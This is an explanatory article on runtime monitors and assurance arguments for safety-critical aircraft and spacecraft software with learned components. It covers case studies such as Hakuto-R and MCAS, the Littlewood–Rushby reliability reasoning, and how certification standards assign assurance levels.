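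Lidar can measure an obstacle directly, but finding a runway in a camera image is harder without machine learning. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that such vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. A monitor without a second view of the runway can only check for signs that the network is likely to be wrong.

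They tested three such monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range the network was designed for. Another measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, detail and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The third examines the network's internal values and rejects an answer if they are unlike those that accompanied correct answers in training.

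The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. The network got 20.2% of the images wrong by a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the runway. All figures below are percentages of the whole test set. The last column shows how many errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught at random |
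|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image appearance | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors roughly halve the undetected errors, but mostly because they reject 41% of the test set. The network was correct on about three-quarters of the rejected images. It is still wrong on 17.7% of the accepted images, compared with 20.2% of all images without any monitor. Only the monitor of internal values does much better than chance at detecting errors, though the position monitor is meant to keep the network inside its operational domain rather than to predict individual mistakes.

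The researchers also damaged the images on purpose. Under heavy noise, the network failed on 82% of them, and the appearance monitor rejected every image. Rejecting every image is safe but leaves the aircraft without a runway detector. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 39%, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too much for use in safety-critical systems. Better results are likely, because they deliberately chose a simple appearance monitor and a real landing system could compare successive images. But the current results fall far short of what is needed for a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

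### When someone can list every right answer

Learned software is far easier to check if engineers already have a complete table of correct outputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems that take their advice from tables their developers computed in advance. The tables are too big for the computers on most aircraft, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. The networks make some mistakes, but a computer can find all of them by comparing the networks' outputs with every entry in the tables.

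A safety net is a second, smaller table that stores the right answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the software checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combination therefore matches the original table at every listed point, however bad the network is, but a worse network needs a bigger safety net. For a simplified system that advises turns, the networks reproduced 99.65% of the entries on average, and everything fitted into 4.8 MiB. A simplified system for climbs and descents reached 97.77% and needed 223 MiB, nearly all of it for the safety net.

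The guarantee covers only the listed points. Real encounters fall between them, so the software rounds each one to the nearest point, and nobody has yet proved that its answers are right between the points. The trial systems are also much smaller than full-scale ones. The trial system for turns assumes that both aircraft fly at a single fixed speed. Each of its parts has 53,792 points, whereas Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion for the equivalent part of ACAS Xu, the version for drones.

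The method therefore works for compressing a known function but not for finding a runway in camera images, because nobody can list every image a camera might take. Engineers also have to trust the original table, since a safety net preserves any bad advice in it.

### Vehicles that cannot stop

A rover in trouble can cut the power to its wheels and wait for instructions. This is a passive safe state, in which a vehicle stays safe without doing anything. The rover's recovery function only has to reach that state, so it can be very short, but an airliner has no such state until it has landed.

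An airliner still has a recoverable set, but it must keep acting to stay inside it. It can circle at a safe height only temporarily, because circling burns fuel. Suppose the planner of an uncrewed cargo aircraft fails when the nearest usable runway is 30 minutes away, and the aircraft burns 2,400 kg of fuel an hour. It must leave for the runway while it still has 1,200 kg, plus enough for the approach and landing. The monitor therefore has to track the remaining fuel, which runways are open, their lengths and the wind at each. The recovery function has to avoid terrain and other aircraft on the way, lower the flaps and landing gear, and land.

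By this point, the recovery function does much of what the proposer does, so the developers still have to assure a large program to the level that the proposer would have needed.

The raw tables for ACAS X, which cover only one hazard, take up hundreds of gigabytes. The table for horizontal manoeuvres still exceeds 2 GB after its developers thinned it by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Large tables are easier to assure than large programs, because the code that reads them is short and a computer can check each entry. However, Christensen and colleagues assume that a pilot decides whether it is safe to follow the system's advice. On an aircraft without a pilot, software would have to make that judgement too.

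The best way to keep the recovery function small is to give it less to do. It can handle a single hazard for a few seconds, for example by pulling up to avoid the ground, and then hand control to a pilot. This works only if a pilot is available and ready. Designers can also use equipment that has already passed the ordinary approval process. Many airliners have autopilots that can land at suitably equipped airports, though someone or something still has to choose the airport. Designers can also restrict the operation so that a passive safe state exists. For example, a drone that flies only over empty land can fall without hurting anyone. Each of these options reduces the autonomy that the large program was supposed to provide.

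### The trade between missed dangers and wrongful refusals

A monitor can err by missing a danger or by intervening when the proposed action was safe. The second error is a wrongful refusal, which aviation engineers call a nuisance activation. Widening the safety margin makes missed dangers rarer but wrongful refusals more common.

The inspection spacecraft shows how severe this trade-off can be. Under its contracts, the position error was at most 0.5 m. Suppose instead that the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The recovery function can still stop the spacecraft in time from a true distance of 4.02 m, which is the 4.52 m threshold minus the 0.5 m allowance for position error. The table gives the chance of each mistake at a single check, when the spacecraft is either at that last safe point or well clear at 6 m.

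| Measured distance at which the monitor intervenes | Misses the danger at 4.02 m | Brakes needlessly at 6 m |
|---|---|---|
| 4.52 m | 15.9% | 0.15% |
| 5.02 m | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 5.52 m | 0.13% | 16.9% |

With one check a second and unrelated errors, the spacecraft would brake unnecessarily at that distance about every 40 seconds at the middle setting and about every six seconds at the bottom one, where it would get little work done. No threshold makes both mistakes rare with this sensor, but halving the sensor's error would cut both to below 0.005% at the middle setting.

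Needless interventions can also cause accidents. A car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind, and an aircraft that climbs to avoid one may climb into real traffic. Christensen and colleagues report that TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace, often raises false alarms and adds to pilots' workload. Crews who have learned to expect false alarms may also be slow to react to a real one.

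### Hakuto-R and the altimeter that was right

A monitor that checks sensor data can wrongly refuse readings as well as actions. The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R, this way in April 2023. The lander estimated its altitude from its measured movements and corrected the estimate with a laser rangefinder. The two agreed until the lander flew over the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. The measured altitude jumped by the same amount, and the lander wrongly refused the reading.

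The software had a filter that rejected any altitude reading too far from the lander's own estimate. ispace (2023) explained that the filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. The filter treated the jump in readings as a sensor failure and blocked the rangefinder's readings from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown, while it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of propellant, then fell. According to SpaceNews, it hit the surface at more than 100 m/s.

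The filter had worked as designed, but its designers had not allowed for a cliff. The company had moved the landing site after the main design review in February 2021. The original site was a plain with few craters, and the simulations for the new one did not adequately represent the terrain along the route. The loss of Ariane 5 was similar, because its software also relied on an assumption that no longer held.

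The refusal was fatal because the lander had no other way to measure its height above the ground and never rechecked whether the rangefinder was usable. Nothing could then correct its height estimate, which was wrong by 5 km. After the rim, a healthy rangefinder would have produced a smooth series of readings that fell at about the lander's descent speed, which a broken one would be unlikely to do. Testing the readings against each other, as in the dynamic consistency check that ASTM describes, might have led the lander to accept the sensor again.

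### MCAS, an intervention without a limit

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) caused far worse harm by intervening when nothing was wrong. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which makes the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as those close to a stall. MCAS corrects this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acts when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is too high.

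The original version took that angle from a single sensor. According to the FAA's review of the aircraft (2020), if the sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser by a set amount, up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, regardless of the stabiliser's current position. Pilots could move it back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. After several cycles, the stabiliser could be so far out of position that the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column. Two aircraft crashed in this way, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

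MCAS had direct authority over an actuator, and no separate mechanism checked its commands or limited their total. Boeing relied on the pilots to do that. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the crews did not respond as Boeing's hazard assessment had assumed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*, the two aircraft had no cockpit indicator of a possible sensor failure, and Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots on MCAS. The FAA also misjudged the risk after the first crash. On that aircraft's previous flight, the crew had met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely, and the agency concluded that an average crew could do the same. The trade publication AIN (2019) reported that an international panel later found the FAA had known too little about what MCAS did to assess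 it properly.

The redesign added the missing limits. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it must stop while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The flight control computers also check each other's stabiliser commands and stop any that are wrong.

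The 5.5-degree limit is a compromise like those in the spacecraft table. Two healthy sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage rarely agree exactly, because of manufacturing tolerances and airflow around the aircraft. A much smaller limit would often switch MCAS off needlessly, and a much larger one would let bad data through.

These safeguards needed checking too. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes a possible processor and memory failure found in simulator tests of the new design. Boeing added more monitors to detect it, and the board's independent experts then tested their thresholds. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on its whole review of the aircraft.

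When two sensors disagree, software can detect that one is wrong but not which one. Boeing could settle for switching MCAS off when this happens because, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out, the aircraft can fly without it. Hakuto-R, however, could not land without knowing its altitude, and a vehicle in that position needs a third source of information to determine which sensor is right.

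## How much safety a probably correct check adds

A proof can depend on a wrong specification or a wrong model of the machine, so an authority mechanism's developers can claim at most that it is probably correct. To compare a vehicle's safety with a target such as one catastrophe in a billion hours, they have to estimate that probability and combine it with how often the proposer goes wrong. Multiplying the two failure rates usually greatly underestimates the risk.

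### Why two failure rates do not multiply

Multiplying two programs' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent. Some situations are harder for both programs, so their failures tend to coincide. Suppose that 1% of situations are hard, and that each program fails in a tenth of the hard ones and in none of the rest. Each program then fails in one situation in a thousand overall. Even if nothing else links their failures, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of situations, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

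*Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* defines the difficulty of a situation as a program's chance of failing in it. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties for programs A and B, and p_A and p_B are their overall failure probabilities, the chance that both fail is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the same situations tend to be hard for both programs. In the example it makes up 99% of the answer. It can also be negative, when situations that are hard for one program tend to be easier for the other. Engineers hope for this when they build two channels in different ways.

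Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1985; journal version 1986) measured how large the effect can be. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program checked radar readings against 15 mostly geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

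Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They paired 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200-test screen. At least two of these 48 programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115 if their failures had been independent. Many contained the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, even though a smaller circle can cover the points when they form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in code from several companies' models.

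Ron and colleagues still recommend running three programs and taking a majority vote, because voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This comparison overstates the gain, since one bad program produced more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for a single program is about 173 failures. Voting also did little about the shared mistake. Of all possible trios, 68% never failed, but the others failed on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419, so nearly all of them probably failed on much the same inputs.

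### A check that may have no faults at all

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid the covariance for one kind of pair. In the early 1990s, one of them had worked on assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main channel had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that they were all correct. The channel was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor must shut down. The backup channel was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

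Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never have a safety-critical failure, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let p_B now be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never does. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

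The two sides may differ because an imperfect B could still work on that demand. Littlewood and Rushby ignore this possibility and assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The right-hand side splits into

P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

Once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The first factor is therefore just p_A, and

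P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

This step would not work for two failure rates. If B fails on a demand, the demand is probably a hard one, so A is more likely to fail on it too. Engineers would then need the covariance between the two channels' failures, and Littlewood and Rushby note that engineers typically do not know it and cannot easily estimate it. B's imperfection, however, is a property of B as a whole and is the same on every demand, so knowing that B is imperfect does not make it more likely that a given demand is hard.

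p_A describes what Littlewood and Rushby call aleatory uncertainty, or chance in the world, and testers can estimate it by counting failures. p_B is harder to interpret as a frequency, because a particular monitor either has a fault or does not. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the monitor as a random pick from all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same job, and p_B is the share of those programs that have a fault. Nobody can sample those programs, so in practice the number that reviewers enter for p_B is a degree of belief, which expresses epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance about the world.

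For an aircraft, whose complex channel works continuously, Littlewood and Rushby replace p_A with a rate per hour, and the argument is otherwise the same. In a divided vehicle, A is the proposer and B has to be the whole authority mechanism, including the monitor and the recovery function, because even a perfect monitor does not help if the recovery function then flies the aircraft into a hill.

### What it takes to reach one in a billion

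Suppose the proposer makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and reviewers put the chance that the authority mechanism is imperfect at one in a thousand. The rate of catastrophes is then at most

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million hours.

This is a thousand times better than the proposer alone, but it misses the target for catastrophic failures by a factor of 100. To meet the target with the same proposer, the doubt about the authority mechanism would have to fall to one in 100,000. A better proposer would allow more doubt:

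| Proposer's dangerous errors | Error-free test hours to support that rate (95% confidence) | Largest doubt that meets one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Littlewood and Rushby consider doubts between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for well-verified software. If they are right, the top two rows are unattainable, and the proposer itself has to be fairly good. Because the probability argument allows for the possibility that the safety proof for the recoverable set is wrong, it requires assumptions about the proposer that the proof did not.

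The figure of one accident in 10 million hours is also an average of two very different cases. Suppose a fleet of a thousand aircraft flies a total of 3 million hours a year. If the authority mechanism is perfect, it never causes an accident. If it is imperfect, and as bad as the derivation assumes, the fleet has an accident every 10,000 hours, or 300 a year. The first would come after about a day, and regulators would ground the fleet long before the 300th. The doubt of one in a thousand is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the fleet ever has such an accident.

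Littlewood and Rushby quote the FAA's description of an acceptable catastrophic failure as one that nobody expects in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. A 99.9% chance of never seeing the failure arguably fits that description, even though the average failure rate doesn't meet the numerical requirement. But the allowance is for one failure condition. If a type had a hundred such mechanisms, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one was faulty would be nearly 10%.

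### When the check causes the accident

So far the authority mechanism can only fail to help. It can also do harm by intervening wrongly, and here the proposer's good behaviour offers no protection. Littlewood and Rushby add a second term for this and weight each kind of failure by its cost. Counting only catastrophes, the total per hour is at most

f × p_miss + h × w × p_false.

Here f is the rate of the proposer's dangerous errors, and p_miss is the probability that the mechanism doesn't catch them all. p_false is the probability that the mechanism sometimes intervenes wrongly, w is how often it would do so if it had that fault, and h is the share of wrong interventions that end in catastrophe.

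The first term is still one in 10 million hours. If p_false is one in a thousand and a faulty mechanism intervenes wrongly once in 100 hours, wrongful interventions occur at an average rate of one in 100,000 hours. The second term then equals the first if h, the share of wrongful interventions that are catastrophic, is one in a hundred, and exceeds it if h is higher. For the inspection spacecraft, which only brakes, h is close to zero. It was much higher for MCAS, which a false sensor reading set off on three known flights, two of which crashed. With h at two-thirds, the second term is about 67 times the first.

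Improving the proposer does not reduce the second term. If h stayed at two-thirds and the proposer erred less than once in 150,000 hours, adding this mechanism would cause more accidents than it prevented. Designers can reduce the term by testing the mechanism for wrongful interventions. Littlewood and Rushby think such testing could support a value of w around one in a thousand. Otherwise, designers need a far smaller doubt, such as one in a million, or an intervention that does little harm.

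### What the doubt has to cover

A perfect check never fails critically, whatever its specification says, so doubt about its perfection must include the chance that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. An onboard monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the cockpit displays while the crew was fighting to regain control.

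That monitor did what its designers had asked. Its rule tested only indirectly for the real problem, a faulty data bus, and an indirect test works better in some situations than in others. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that such a rule has a failure rate, which no proof about the code can reduce. This seriously restricts the theorem, because the covariance between the rule's failures and the proposer's then matters again, since the situations where the proposer fails may be the ones where the rule is unreliable.

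Shared equipment is the other source of common failures. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system had selected as healthier could no longer send commands. A separate device watched the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The alarm therefore depended on the same mistaken judgement of the computers' health as the pumps did. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

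Littlewood and Rushby put such causes into a separate term, M, so that the rate of missed dangers is at most M + f × p_miss. Suppose the inspection spacecraft's planner and monitor share a position sensor that gives both a wrong position once in a million hours. M is then ten times the earlier figure of one in 10 million, and removing all doubt about the software would reduce the total by only about a tenth. British nuclear assessors recommend against claiming fewer than one common-cause failure in 100,000 demands, however good the design looks.

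The probability that a monitor is imperfect has to be estimated by judgement. By the same arithmetic as for test hours, supporting a figure of one in 1,000 from counts alone would take about 3,000 comparable monitors, each examined thoroughly enough to reveal any fault, with none found. No such collection exists. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection, and they chose a cautious one in 100 for their example.

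A reviewer's judgements about the two parts can also be linked. A reviewer who sees the proposer fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and should then trust the authority mechanism less as well. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) give a rule for reviewers who don't know how their beliefs are linked, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". A reviewer who is 95% sure that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same limit for p_B, can be at least 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The rule gives no limit for the other 15%. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, instead require the simple channel to be only "quasi-perfect", with a failure probability so small that it would probably never fail in a whole fleet.

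### Learning from flights without an accident

Flying hours without a failure should reduce doubt about the check, and Bayesian inference is the standard way to calculate by how much. It starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate, and updates it with the evidence. But nobody can justify a whole prior distribution. With conservative Bayesian inference, reviewers state only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the distribution consistent with those beliefs that gives the most pessimistic result.

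Suppose the reviewers' only belief is that, with probability θ, the system will never fail in the way at issue. The worst distribution puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate λ. After T hours without a failure, the expected failure rate is

(1 − θ)λe^(−λT) / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λT)).

A large λ would probably have shown itself by now, and a small one does little harm. The worst case lies in between, near λ = 1/T, and whatever λ is, the expected rate cannot exceed

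(1 − θ)/(θ × 2.718 × T).

If θ is 99.9%, about 368,000 clean hours bring this below one in a billion. If θ is 90%, it takes 41 million hours. The calculation with no prior belief gave 3 billion hours, although it required 95% confidence in the rate rather than a low average. Most of the reduction comes from the prior confidence, so a mistake in it matters a great deal.

Someone also has to fly those hours before the evidence exists. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal by Peter Bishop and colleagues for doing this in stages, starting with a few vehicles and expanding the fleet as its clean record supports predictions further ahead. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case values for the probability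 that software will keep operating without failure.

Failure-free hours count for less if they resemble each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when prior evidence is weak, further successes can lower a cautious reviewer's confidence. A very long run of successes might mean that the software is excellent or that the tests keep repeating the same easy case, and a reviewer who must assume the worst may lean towards the second explanation.

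The records also need to distinguish missed dangers from needless interventions. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows an action or intervenes, with a log that shows when it was wrong but not which of these errors it made. They find that claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when reviewers try to use it cautiously. It is hard to tell whether an intervention was needed, because a car that braked and stayed safe might have been safe anyway. Someone has to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that the conclusions drawn from those simulations are right.

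### Checks that need learning themselves

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) extends the idea of a possibly perfect guard to systems that contain AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while they run. They concede that the guard may need AI too, since perception is difficult without it, and they want any such guard to differ in design from the system it monitors and to be demonstrably more reliable.

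A neural network guard that looks for obstacles will certainly miss one eventually, so p_B is 1 and the theorem's bound is p_A, the same as with no guard. Engineers can still use the guard's measured failure rate, but they cannot multiply it by the proposer's rate without knowing the covariance between the two systems' failures. If the proposer misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the learned guard misses one in 10,000, engineers can safely claim only that both miss the same obstacle at most once in 10,000. A plain geometric detector like the one in Perception Simplex detects less, but it might be perfect within its stated limits. Only because of that possibility can its developers multiply p_A by a p_B below 1.

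## What the rules allow the division to change

Regulators decide which assurance level each part must meet. They do not let a company multiply its planner's error rate by its doubt about the authority mechanism and submit the result. If a company puts a Level A mechanism between a planner and the actuators, the ordinary rules for aircraft allow the planner to meet a lower level, but no lower than Level C when the hazard is catastrophic. The rules for learned software are unfinished, and a learned planner might not be allowed to go that low.

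### How a system shares out its assurance levels

DO-178C's provision on safety monitoring applies when a monitor watches a function for failures that would cause a particular harm. Developers may then give the monitored software the level that matches the loss of the function, rather than its worst misbehaviour. Suppose a route planner could fly an aircraft into a hill, but the pilots would have only slightly more work if it stopped. With a suitable monitor, this provision alone would let developers lower the planner from Level A to Level D.

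The standard attaches three conditions. The monitor must meet the level that matches the worst failure of the function it watches. Developers must show that the monitor will detect its intended faults whenever detection matters. No single failure may both cause the harm and disable the monitor or the protection it triggers. The detection condition is the hardest to meet for a learned planner, which can fail in ways that nobody has listed. A monitor can still meet it for a keep-out zone, because the recoverable set covers every possible command.

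However, software levels come from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, not from DO-178C alone. ARP4754A, the 2010 edition of SAE International's guidance, gives a stricter method, and the FAA still cited it in its 2024 roadmap. ARP4754B has replaced that edition, so a new project has to check its levels against the later text.

Engineers begin with one feared event and use a fault tree to find each smallest set of functions whose errors would together cause it. ARP4754A calls this a functional failure set, and each function in it is a member. If an error in one function is enough to cause the event, that function forms a set by itself. The engineers then show that the members of each set are independent and choose from the permitted levels:

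| Worst effect of the event | Set with one member | Larger set, one strong member | Larger set, two equal members | Floor for the other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A | B and B | C |
| Hazardous | B | B | C and C | D |

Each of the other members takes the level that matches the worst effect of an error in that member alone, but never a level below the floor. A function that belongs to several sets takes the highest level that any of them requires. Dividing the system into more pieces does not remove the requirement that every set that can lead to a catastrophic event contain one member at Level A or two at Level B.

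ARP4754A calls for two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that the members do different things from different requirements, so that one misunderstood requirement cannot introduce errors into all of them. Independence of development means that the teams, tools, languages or hardware differ enough to make the same mistake unlikely in each. A planner and a monitor do different jobs, which helps with functional independence. But if both get the position of a space station from the same camera network, that network forms a set by itself and needs Level A.

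### A learned planner behind a Level A mechanism

Suppose a learned planner chooses the route of a cargo aircraft, and an authority mechanism keeps the aircraft clear of the ground. The feared event, a crash into terrain, happens if the planner proposes a path into a hill and the mechanism permits it, so the planner and the mechanism form one set.

The mechanism may also form a set by itself, because its error alone could cause a catastrophe. A recovery function that can climb and turn could steer a healthy aircraft into a hill even if the planner made no mistake, much as MCAS pushed down the noses of two airliners. The mechanism then needs Level A whatever the planner does, so the two parts cannot both be Level B. They can both be Level B only if wrongly refusing an action cannot cause a catastrophe, as with an inspection spacecraft that only brakes.

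With the mechanism at Level A, the planner's level depends on what an error in the planner can do while the mechanism works. At worst, the mechanism keeps refusing its proposals and the aircraft loses the planner altogether. The effect of that loss varies widely:

| If the planner stops | Effect of the loss | Level for the loss | Planner's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot takes over with slightly more work | Minor | D | C, because of the floor |
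| A pilot takes over in conditions that significantly reduce safety margins | Major | C | C |
| Nobody is on board, and the mechanism can land only with a serious risk to a few people on the ground | Hazardous | B | B |
| Nobody is on board, and the mechanism can only circle over a city until the fuel runs out | Catastrophic | A | A |

In the bottom row, the division does not lower the planner's assurance level. The mechanism prevents an immediate crash, but the aircraft still depends on the planner to land safely. A company can lower the planner's level only by building a recovery function that can land the aircraft and assuring that function to Level A.

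Level C also offers limited relief, because it keeps most of DO-178C's objectives. Developers of a hand-written planner avoid much of the independent checking and the most demanding coverage tests. Developers of a neural network gain almost nothing, because they must still write detailed requirements.

At Level D, DO-178C no longer requires developers to verify detailed requirements or measure structural coverage. They mainly test the program against its top-level requirements, which they can do with a neural network. The division would therefore help a learned planner most at Level D, but the lowest level allowed for a catastrophic hazard is Level C. For a hazardous event, the lowest level allowed is Level D, which a learned planner could meet if its loss has minor effects.

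### A smaller discount for spacecraft

European space standards also let a safeguard lower the demands on other software, but by only one step. Under ECSS-Q-ST-80C (2017 revision), a piece of software's category depends on how severe the failure of its function would be and on whether there is a "compensating provision", which can be hardware, other software or an operating procedure. If the provision is software, it takes the category that the original software would have had without it. Engineers must also show that the provision is effective, including that it acts before the harm occurs.

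Putting a checking mechanism between the planner and the spacecraft's actions reduces verification work most when no lives are at stake. Suppose the inspection spacecraft is working near a crewed station, where a collision could kill people. Its planner belongs in Category A if nothing checks it, and in Category B if a Category A mechanism does. This saves little work, because a third party must verify software in both categories. If the station is empty and the worst outcome is the loss of the mission, the mechanism belongs in Category B and the planner in Category C, which does not need third-party verification.

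An operating procedure in which ground controllers watch the approach and send a command to stop could be the cheapest provision, but the spacecraft would have to stay much further away. Its intervention distance of 4.52 m allows only 1.5 s for the whole reaction, and controllers could not react that quickly.

### A standard without a floor

ASTM F3269-21 sets no minimum assurance level for the proposer, which can be a neural network with no assurance. ARP4754A would require at least Level C for the same network if the hazard were catastrophic.

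ASTM standards are voluntary, and following one earns no approval unless a regulator accepts it as a way of meeting a rule. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have accepted F3269 as a general route to approval for aircraft that carry people, and the FAA's roadmap does not mention it. Torens and colleagues compared a system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft with F3269, and a monitoring language with the objectives of DO-178C. Their comparisons show what an applicant for approval might argue.

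The FAA lists run-time assurance as a research subject. It wants to know whether the designers got the monitor's model right, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why the backup isn't used all the time if it can guarantee safe performance.

The inspection spacecraft cannot do its job using the backup all the time, because its recovery function can brake but cannot inspect anything. That option is much harder to rule out for an uncrewed cargo aircraft whose recovery function can choose a runway, fly there and land. The planner might then offer little more than a shorter route or lower fuel consumption, and its makers would have to explain why that justifies flying unassured software.

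The FAA's roadmap describes a "safety continuum", in which society accepts more risk from a small drone than from a scheduled airliner. The agency thinks Level D may be appropriate for a system on a small drone even if the system's failure could lead to loss of control. The developers of a learned controller for such a drone might therefore face modest requirements even without an authority mechanism. Adding one would make the drone safer but would do little to reduce those requirements.

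Britain's Military Aviation Authority supports the division more explicitly. *MAA/RN/2025/04* (2025), its notice on AI in military aircraft, advises designers to reduce the criticality of AI components as far as practicable. It suggests using traditionally developed safety monitors to bound the behaviour of the whole system. For drones outside the full certification process, it also lists "safety net" designs, manual overrides and "kill" switches as possible remedies when software that adapts in flight leaves a gap in assurance.

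The notice does not specify by how many levels a monitor can lower the required assurance. Applicants for certified aircraft must agree their approach with the regulator case by case. They must also set performance targets for the AI component and show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. The Military Aviation Authority adds that such a component cannot be tested in every foreseeable condition, and that testing does not replace development assurance.

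### What EASA asks of the learned part

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets limits for early applications. Networks trained on labelled examples may go no higher than Level C, and networks that find patterns in unlabelled data may go no higher than Level D. The paper leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue, which matters because trial and error is a natural way to train a planner.

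Lowering a learned planner from Level A to Level C behind an authority mechanism would seem to fit within these limits, but EASA adds that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". A constituent is the learned model together with the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Read narrowly, the sentence only prohibits developers from assigning a lower level to individual parts of a constituent, so an authority mechanism outside the constituent could still lower the level of the whole constituent.

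Bezzecchi and colleagues seem to read the wording more broadly, to mean that a learned component gets no credit or reduction simply because it is part of a larger system. If that rules out credit for an outside monitor too, the planner stays at Level A and EASA will not accept it. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but a company would be wise to agree on the reading with EASA before building anything.

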